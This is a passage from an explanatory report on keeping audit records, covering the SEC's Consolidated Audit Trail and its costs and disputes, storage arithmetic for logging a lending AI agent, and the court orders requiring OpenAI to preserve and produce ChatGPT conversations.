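Spoken orders are harder to capture. On some exchange floors, people call out orders and quotes, and one proposal for recording them would have required each floor participant to hire a full-time employee solely for that task. The SEC thought firms could find cheaper methods, but exempted these spoken orders and quotes until July 2030.

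### Actions without reasons

The audit trail records what a trading algorithm did, but not why. This matters for spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to mislead others about demand. The trail might show that a firm placed large orders to buy, sold shares at a higher price and then cancelled the buy orders, hundreds of times in a day. That would be good reason to investigate, but a legitimate algorithm that withdraws its orders whenever prices move could leave a similar pattern.

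Investigators would need the firm's code, settings or employees' messages to tell the two apart, and the trail does not collect these. If the trader were an AI agent, the trail would also lack its instructions and the documents it had read.

### Why it cost more than the forecast

In 2016 the SEC expected the database to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Cuts reduced it to $188 million by November of that year, and the budget for 2026 is about $156 million.

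In an order approving further cuts, the SEC (2026) attributes the overrun largely to increased trading activity. The order gives cloud computing figures from which one can calculate the cost per event.

| Year | Events | Cloud fees | Cloud fees per million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 109 trillion | $136 million | $1.25 |
| 2023 | 116 trillion | $128 million | $1.10 |
| 2024 | 154 trillion | $135 million | $0.88 |

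The 2016 plan projected 58 billion records a day, or 14.6 trillion a year. The 2024 volume averaged about 611 billion a day, more than ten times as many. Options quotes alone rose from a median of 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

The forecast implied a running cost of $3.82 per million records. At 2024 volumes, even the $248 million budget would have come to only $1.61 per million. The forecast therefore greatly underestimated the number of records but overestimated the cost of handling each one. Still, under the plan, the total cost could rise with market activity without limit until the SEC approved a spending cap in March 2026.

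Of the $188 million budget, about $122 million (65%) was for cloud computing and $54 million (29%) for the operator. That breakdown has no separate figure for linking reports, but the cuts the SEC approved suggest that linking is a major expense. The exchanges expected the seven approved changes to save $55 million to $73 million a year. One eliminates the provisional set of links produced by noon on the first day. Another reduces the reprocessing of late reports, which can force the operator to rebuild chains it has already completed. Others let the exchanges delete options market makers' quotes after six months and all other data after three years.

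These budgets exclude what brokers spend on preparing and correcting their own reports. In April 2026 the SEC was still asking brokers for current figures. Savings on the central system can also increase brokers' costs. The exchanges had drafted a larger package of savings, worth $70 million to $90 million a year, but did not submit it because industry groups objected that parts of it would impose new costs on brokers. One part would have given brokers less time to review and correct their errors. Another would have abolished customer codes, which would probably have led regulators to send brokers more requests for information.

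### The dispute over funding

The exchanges and FINRA paid the whole cost of the trail from 2012 until a funding model took effect, according to CAT LLC, the company they jointly own to run it. In 2023 the SEC approved a model that charged a third to the exchanges and FINRA, a third to buyers' brokers and a third to sellers' brokers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association, a trade group, challenged the model in court.

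In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding model. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) explains that the court had two objections, neither of them to the three-way split: the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass their third on to brokers, who could then have ended up paying everything, and it had left actual costs out of its economic analysis. The court did not decide whether the trail itself was lawful.

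The SEC approved a replacement in March 2026. It keeps the split, bars the exchanges from passing on their share through a new dedicated fee, and stops billing brokers after 31 March 2028. The exchanges may still try to recover the money by raising other fees, subject to SEC review. The American Securities Association went back to court eight days after the approval.

Brokers also object that they have no vote on how the system spends their money. They sit only on an advisory committee. The SEC cannot easily give them a vote, because another appeals court ruled in 2022 that only the exchanges and FINRA may vote on the committees that run such joint plans. Each exchange has one vote, and FINRA complained in 2025 that four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes.

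On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 613 and run the trail itself. Exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same data directly to the SEC or an organisation it chose, and Congress would provide the money (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, by the brokers' trade association SIFMA, supports this kind of change. According to Legis1, FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and Cboe have also supported funding through Congress. Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

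Investors would probably still bear much of the cost. The SEC recoups the money Congress gives it by charging fees to the exchanges, which charge brokers, who charge their customers. But Congress would have to approve the budget each year, whereas the exchanges' committee never needed congressional approval for its budget.

### The dispute over personal data

The original plan required the database to hold customers' names, addresses, social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In 2020 the SEC waived the last three for individuals, and in February 2025 it waived the names, addresses and birth years of Americans. In January 2026 it ended the collection of names, addresses and birth dates for all customers and ordered the deletion of those already in the system. The SEC expects this to save $7 million to $9 million a year.

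The American Securities Association's president has called the trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed people to hackers and warrantless government surveillance. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the association also pointed to an investigation into leaked SEC case files. That leak is a better argument against trusting the SEC with data than against the trail's design, so it is hard to reconcile with the fact that the association later welcomed the SEC's plan to take over.

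Removing names makes a theft of the database less harmful but only partly addresses the complaint about surveillance. Regulators can still use the code to follow one customer's trading across brokers, and they can ask a broker for the customer's name.

### Whether the trail helps enforcement

The SEC uses the trail to investigate spoofing and similar manipulation, and says it is the only source that gives regulators order-level data across markets. The New York Stock Exchange has said it needs the customer codes to meet its own supervisory duties. A manipulator can place misleading orders through one broker and trade through another, and neither broker's records would show the whole scheme.

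The case for the trail is weaker for offences that depend mainly on completed trades. To investigate someone who bought shares before a takeover announcement, regulators need to know who bought, how many and when. Blue sheets provide this, including the customer's name, which the trail no longer holds. The value of the trail therefore depends heavily on how many investigations need records of cancelled or rerouted orders. In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether the trail was necessary and whether other sources would be enough.

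### What agent records can borrow

Shared codes are the easiest part of the design to copy. The lender and the fraud company could both log the same request code for the fraud check, much as the delegation field in the Agent Flight Recorder allows. They would need to log it from the start, as Guda and colleagues learned from their missing case numbers.

Agents could also avoid some of the audit trail's days-long delay in linking records, because software can attach the lender's application number to each request as it sends it. This is harder if the fraud company checks many applicants in one batch, just as brokers sometimes combine several customers' orders, because each applicant would then need a separate code.

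The two companies could copy the error checks by comparing their lists of requests every night. If a request appeared in only one list, they would find the gap while both still had the data to fix it.

The standard set of events is much harder to copy for agents. An order has a price and a quantity, and only a limited number of things can happen to it. An agent's step might be any search, calculation or message, and two companies could describe the same fraud check differently. Even with orders, the operator receives reports in various formats and spends computing power converting them. A common format for agents could more realistically cover only the sender, recipient, time and request code, and let each company store the payload in its own way.

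A central database may also be unnecessary for loans. Regulators looking for market manipulation often don't know which orders matter, so they have to search across firms. But an investigation into a loan refusal usually starts with a complaint about a known application. If both companies had kept their logs and used the same code, a regulator could request and join the two sets of entries without collecting every applicant's records in one place.

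## What it costs to keep an agent's full records

A regulator can join two companies' logs only if both companies have kept them. The securities audit trail costs about $156 million a year, mostly because of its volume, but storage is one of the smallest costs for a single lender. Paying people to review refusals is one of the largest. Detailed records also carry a legal risk, because a court can order a company to keep or hand over data it had promised to delete.

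### How much text an agent reads

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the software that runs an agent usually sends it everything so far at each step: the agent's instructions, the loan application, and all earlier tool results and replies. If a lender's agent calls the model twelve times for one application, a lender that saves every input in full would save the same application form twelve times.

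Models process text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. Suppose the model receives c tokens at the first step and g more at each later one. The inputs are then c, c + g, c + 2g and so on, and over N steps they add up to

whole inputs = Nc + gN(N − 1)/2.

If the lender saves only the text that is new at each step, it needs

new text = c + g(N − 1).

The first amount grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so an agent that takes twice as many steps needs almost four times the space. The table assumes 5,000 tokens at the first step, 3,000 more at each step after that, and four bytes per token.

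| Length of run | Whole inputs | New text only |
|---|---|---|
| 12 steps | 258,000 tokens (1.03 MB) | 38,000 tokens (0.15 MB) |
| 200 steps | 60.7 million tokens (243 MB) | 602,000 tokens (2.4 MB) |

Saving only new text loses nothing if the lender can put the pieces back together in order. If the software replaces earlier text with a summary, as it may during a long run to save space, the lender also has to save the summary and record which text it replaced. The lender could also store a 32-byte hash of the whole input at each step, so that an investigator could check the reassembled text against what the model received.

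### Storage and indexing

Suppose the lender handles a million applications a year, cloud storage costs €0.02 per gigabyte per month, and a log-search service charges €0.50 to index each gigabyte.

| Records of a million runs | Size | Storage for 12 months | Indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 steps, new text only | 152 GB | €36 | €76 |
| 12 steps, whole inputs | 1,032 GB | €248 | €516 |
| 200 steps, new text only | 2,408 GB | €578 | €1,204 |
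| 200 steps, whole inputs | 242,800 GB | €58,272 | €121,400 |

These prices are round assumptions, but even if they were ten times higher, storing and indexing the lending agent's full inputs would cost less than €8,000 a year. The choice of method matters much more for an agent that takes 200 steps.

Scanned documents take up more space than text. If each application came with 5 MB of payslips and identity documents, storing a million sets for a year would cost €1,200.

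### Measurements from Proof of Execution

In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) measured how much space an agent's event records take. In their design, a "contract" sets out in advance what an agent may do, a gateway allows or refuses each action, and a recorder signs the events. The full record of a run consists of the contract, the events, and a "replay context" that holds what someone would need to run the case again. This includes the outside information the agent received and the versions of the model, policies and tools.

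In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, the record of a standard run with eight events took 3.1 KB, or 1.1 KB after compression. At 10,000 runs a day, a month of compressed events would take about 330 MB. These figures exclude captured inputs such as tool responses and retrieved documents. Rhodes and Kang expect that captured inputs may make the records 10 to 100 times larger for an agent that reads a lot of text, but they did not measure this. Elsewhere they describe captured inputs as the largest part of the 1.1 KB, which contradicts their results table, where the sizes exclude those inputs.

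The lending agent's records fall within the expected range if it saves only new text. At Rhodes and Kang's uncompressed size per event, its twelve events would take about 4.7 KB, and the 152 KB of new text is about 33 times as large. Whole inputs would be about 220 times as large as the events, which is above the expected range. For a 200-step run, whole inputs would be more than 3,000 times as large as the events.

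The prototype also keeps its index small by indexing only 0.15 KB of basic information per run and retrieving the rest on request. For a million loan applications, the index would take up 150 MB, and its fields could include the application number and the policy version.

Captured inputs take up most of the storage space, but a replay needs them. Rhodes and Kang prove that a replay gives the same result as the original run if the record contains every input and the software always does the same thing with the same inputs. This proof often doesn't apply to language models, because they can produce different outputs from the same inputs.

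They also prove a limit on how often a record can pass all the checks and still hide a violation. Apart from a negligible chance of someone breaking the cryptography, the limit is

ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock,

where the three terms are the probabilities that an action goes unrecorded, that an input goes undeclared, and that the recorder's clock fails. If one run in 1,000 used an undeclared input, the proof could not promise a failure rate below 0.1%, however strong the signatures were. Even a perfect record would show only that the agent kept to its contract, not that its decision was right.

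Rhodes and Kang tested the design on one computer, and both work for AlphaBitCore, the company behind it. The record sizes they report are plausible because they depend mainly on the fields in each event. The design added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, but that figure may not hold for a large system.

### Engineering, replays and human review

The other costs depend mostly on people's time. The table gives rough figures for the same lender, assuming it refuses 300,000 of its million applicants and receives 1,000 complaints a year.

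| Cost | Assumptions | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Storing and indexing new text | Prices as above | €112 |
| Storing scanned documents | 5 MB per application | €1,200 |
| Keeping one old model | Open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each | €34 |
| Redacting personal data | A small model reads all new text at €0.10 per million tokens; staff spend five minutes on each of 1% of the files | €37,000 |
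| Replaying disputed cases | 200 runs per complaint, at €3 per million tokens read | €155,000 |
| Engineering | Two engineers at €100,000 each | €200,000 |
| Reviewing refusals | Ten minutes each, at €40 an hour | €2,000,000 |

Keeping an agent's full records takes engineering work beyond switching on a log. Guda and colleagues' company had to change and retest every tool because its records lacked case numbers. That work costs about the same whether a lender has a thousand applicants or a million, so small lenders pay more per decision.

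Keeping an old model costs little if the lender has the files, but running it requires powerful hardware. A lender that uses a model on its supplier's servers can't store a copy, so it would have to negotiate continued access.

Ten minutes of review costs €6.67 per refusal, and 300,000 reviews take 50,000 hours, roughly the work of 30 full-time employees. The lender already employs a reviewer at step 11, so it would bear some of this cost even without keeping full records, but fuller records take longer to read. The 38,000 tokens of new text come to about 28,500 words. A reviewer could read less than a tenth of that in ten minutes, and reading all of it would take two hours and cost about €79 per refusal.

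The lender therefore has to choose what the reviewer sees. The ratio, the limit and the date of the policy would fit on one screen and would have been enough to expose the lending agent's fault. At almost no cost, software could also check the policy version in every refusal against the lender's register and leave people to handle the mismatches. Reviewing a random 5% of refusals would cost €100,000 a year. It would probably reveal a faulty policy that affected hundreds of applicants but miss most mistakes that affected only one.

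An early study of the AI Act also estimated that human oversight would cost more than record-keeping. In 2021, the think tank CEPS and its partners estimated for the European Commission that complying with the proposed law would cost about €29,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. That included about €7,800 for human oversight and €4,400 for documentation and record-keeping. The study assumed that companies were doing none of this work already, so many would have paid less. It also predates today's agents and the final text of the Act, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest.

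### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

None of these figures includes the cost of a lawsuit. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI for copying its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers also argued that people could use ChatGPT to read their articles without paying. Records of users' conversations could show how often this happened, but OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it.

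In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. The publishers later raised the matter again, and OpenAI had still not told her whether it would do so. On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

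According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions, as well as most businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. If a lending agent had sent an applicant's income and debts to one of those models that summer, OpenAI might have had to keep them because of a copyright dispute that didn't involve the lender. The order did not cover ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu versions. It also didn't affect businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored their data.

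The next day, OpenAI (2025) sent Wang a letter asking her to reconsider. The company argued that the order made it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses and governments. Wang declined to lift the order. She was concerned that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely to delete their conversations, in which case the surviving records would understate how often this happened.

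In a longer objection on 3 June, OpenAI (2025) attacked that theory and described the burden:

- It already had tens of billions of conversations from which the publishers could take a sample, and they had produced no evidence that the deleted ones were different.
- By the publishers' own estimate, at least 99.994% of the data had nothing to do with their claims.
- Full compliance would take months of engineering work and cost a sum that the public version of the document blacks out.
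- Businesses that used OpenAI's models through their own software could not choose which records to delete, so they could not be covering their tracks.

The last point is persuasive, because if every record disappears after 30 days, whatever it contains, the remaining records are not biased in the way Wang feared. The first point is weaker, because nobody can show what conversations contained once they are deleted. Comparing a sample of deleted conversations with a sample of the others would have tested the theory, and Wang endorsed a plan to do so in late May. But she kept the full order in the meantime, including for business data.

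District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they might be infringing copyright.

The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months. The two sides agreed the terms in October, in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving conversations from accounts linked to a list of website domains, most of which appear to belong to news sites. Users elsewhere who deleted a conversation in the summer of 2025 therefore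 could not assume it was gone, even after the order ended.

### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

A separate dispute concerned conversations that OpenAI had already stored. The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations and later asked for 120 million, but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. They gave OpenAI a list of the conversations in August 2025.

Preparing the sample took months. OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that December that it compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only a few details such as the date remain searchable. To find every mention of The New York Times, it would have to decompress billions of conversations. It also had to remove names, contact details and identifying numbers from the sample. In a November letter, OpenAI (2025) called this "technically complicated" and expected to finish by the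 end of the month, but it was still working on 10 December. The publishers dispute part of this account. In July 2026 they accused OpenAI of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's output, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

A lender could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Compressed files are cheap to store, but without an index of application numbers, the lender would have to open all of them to find one applicant's records. Indexing the numbers when the agent runs would cost a few cents.

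In October 2025 the publishers demanded all 20 million conversations. OpenAI offered to search for the relevant ones instead. The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their works, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample, reasoning that conversations with no news content might be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use, an exception in US copyright law.

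OpenAI objected that removing names does not make a conversation private. Someone may discuss their finances, immigration status or a secret trading strategy without giving a name, and these users had no chance to object. Wang considered the safeguards sufficient. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) lists three: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order limiting how the parties could use the material. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, finding her rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (quoted in ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*).

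OpenAI was right that removing names can leave people identifiable, since a colleague might still recognise a payslip from its employer, salary and date. OpenAI had a weaker case for having so much data in the first place. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues that a company serious about privacy would not keep data longer than it needs to.

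In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million records, from before it introduced a filter to stop its models reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked for penalties. Their lawyer accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence", according to the Associated Press's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), and OpenAI called the allegations false. In August OpenAI said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on providing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

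It is unclear whether the evidence justified the effort. OpenAI counted only 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The count is OpenAI's own and leaves out close paraphrases. It also doesn't show whether users deleted the most incriminating conversations. In September the parties asked Stein to decide central questions without a trial. He had yet to rule when Rijo (2026) reported on the case on 2 November in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

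### Keeping evidence and erasing personal data

A lender in the EU faces a similar conflict. The GDPR requires it to keep personal data no longer than necessary, and Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. There are exceptions for data that the lender must process under EU or national law, and for data it needs for legal claims. The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs would normally come under the first exception. An American court order alone would not, although the lender might be able to rely on the exception for legal claims.

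Erasure can also harm the person who asks for it. Suppose the loan applicant has their data erased in August, after the minimum retention period has expired, and the lender discovers the outdated policy in November. The lender might no longer be able to tell that this applicant was affected. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, people who expect a dispute can instead ask the lender to keep their data but stop using it for other purposes. Few applicants are likely to know this, so the lender could mention it when someone asks for erasure.

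The lender can reduce the conflict by keeping payloads for a shorter time than events. It might delete payslips and credit files after seven months but keep the list of events for several years. An investigator could then no longer check whether the agent had read the income correctly. The policy text from step 5 contains nothing about the applicant, so the lender can store one copy of each version for as long as it likes and record in each application which version the agent used. That would preserve the evidence of the lending agent's fault after the most sensitive documents were deleted. The link between an applicant and a policy version is still personal data, so the lender needs a reason to keep it and a date for deleting it.

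Storing old payloads separately limits who can see them. OpenAI put the preserved conversations in a locked system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. A lender could do the same with files it needs only for complaints. It could also use separate keys to release single payloads to an auditor, as in the Agent Flight Recorder. These measures make misuse less likely, but a thief might still reach the data, and a court can order the lender to produce it.

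Destroying keys helps with backups, which are hard to search and change. The lender encrypts each applicant's payloads with a separate random key, and destroying that key makes every backup copy unreadable at once. This works only if no copy of the key survives and the lender cannot derive it again, which rules out keys like the Flight Recorder's. Copies that someone has already decrypted, such as a file sent to an auditor, remain readable.

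Hashes left in the log can reveal erased data too. If the lender hashed only the monthly income, anyone with the log could use a computer to hash every whole number from 0 to 10,000 almost instantly and see which one matched. To prevent this, the lender can attach a long random number to the income before hashing, and destroy that number together with the key.

All these methods depend on the lender being free to delete records. In the United States, a lender that can expect a lawsuit has to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence, and destroying a key could count as destroying the evidence. Staff therefore need a way to suspend deletion for only the affected applications. Case numbers make this possible, since a complaint about a loan usually names the applicant. The order against OpenAI covered nearly everything because nobody could say in advance which conversations mattered.

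A lender can ask its model supplier not to store applicants' data, which leaves the supplier with no copy that a court could order it to preserve. This avoided the problem for OpenAI's zero-retention customers. But the lender then has to save the agent's inputs and outputs itself as they arrive, because it can't recover them from the supplier after a complaint.
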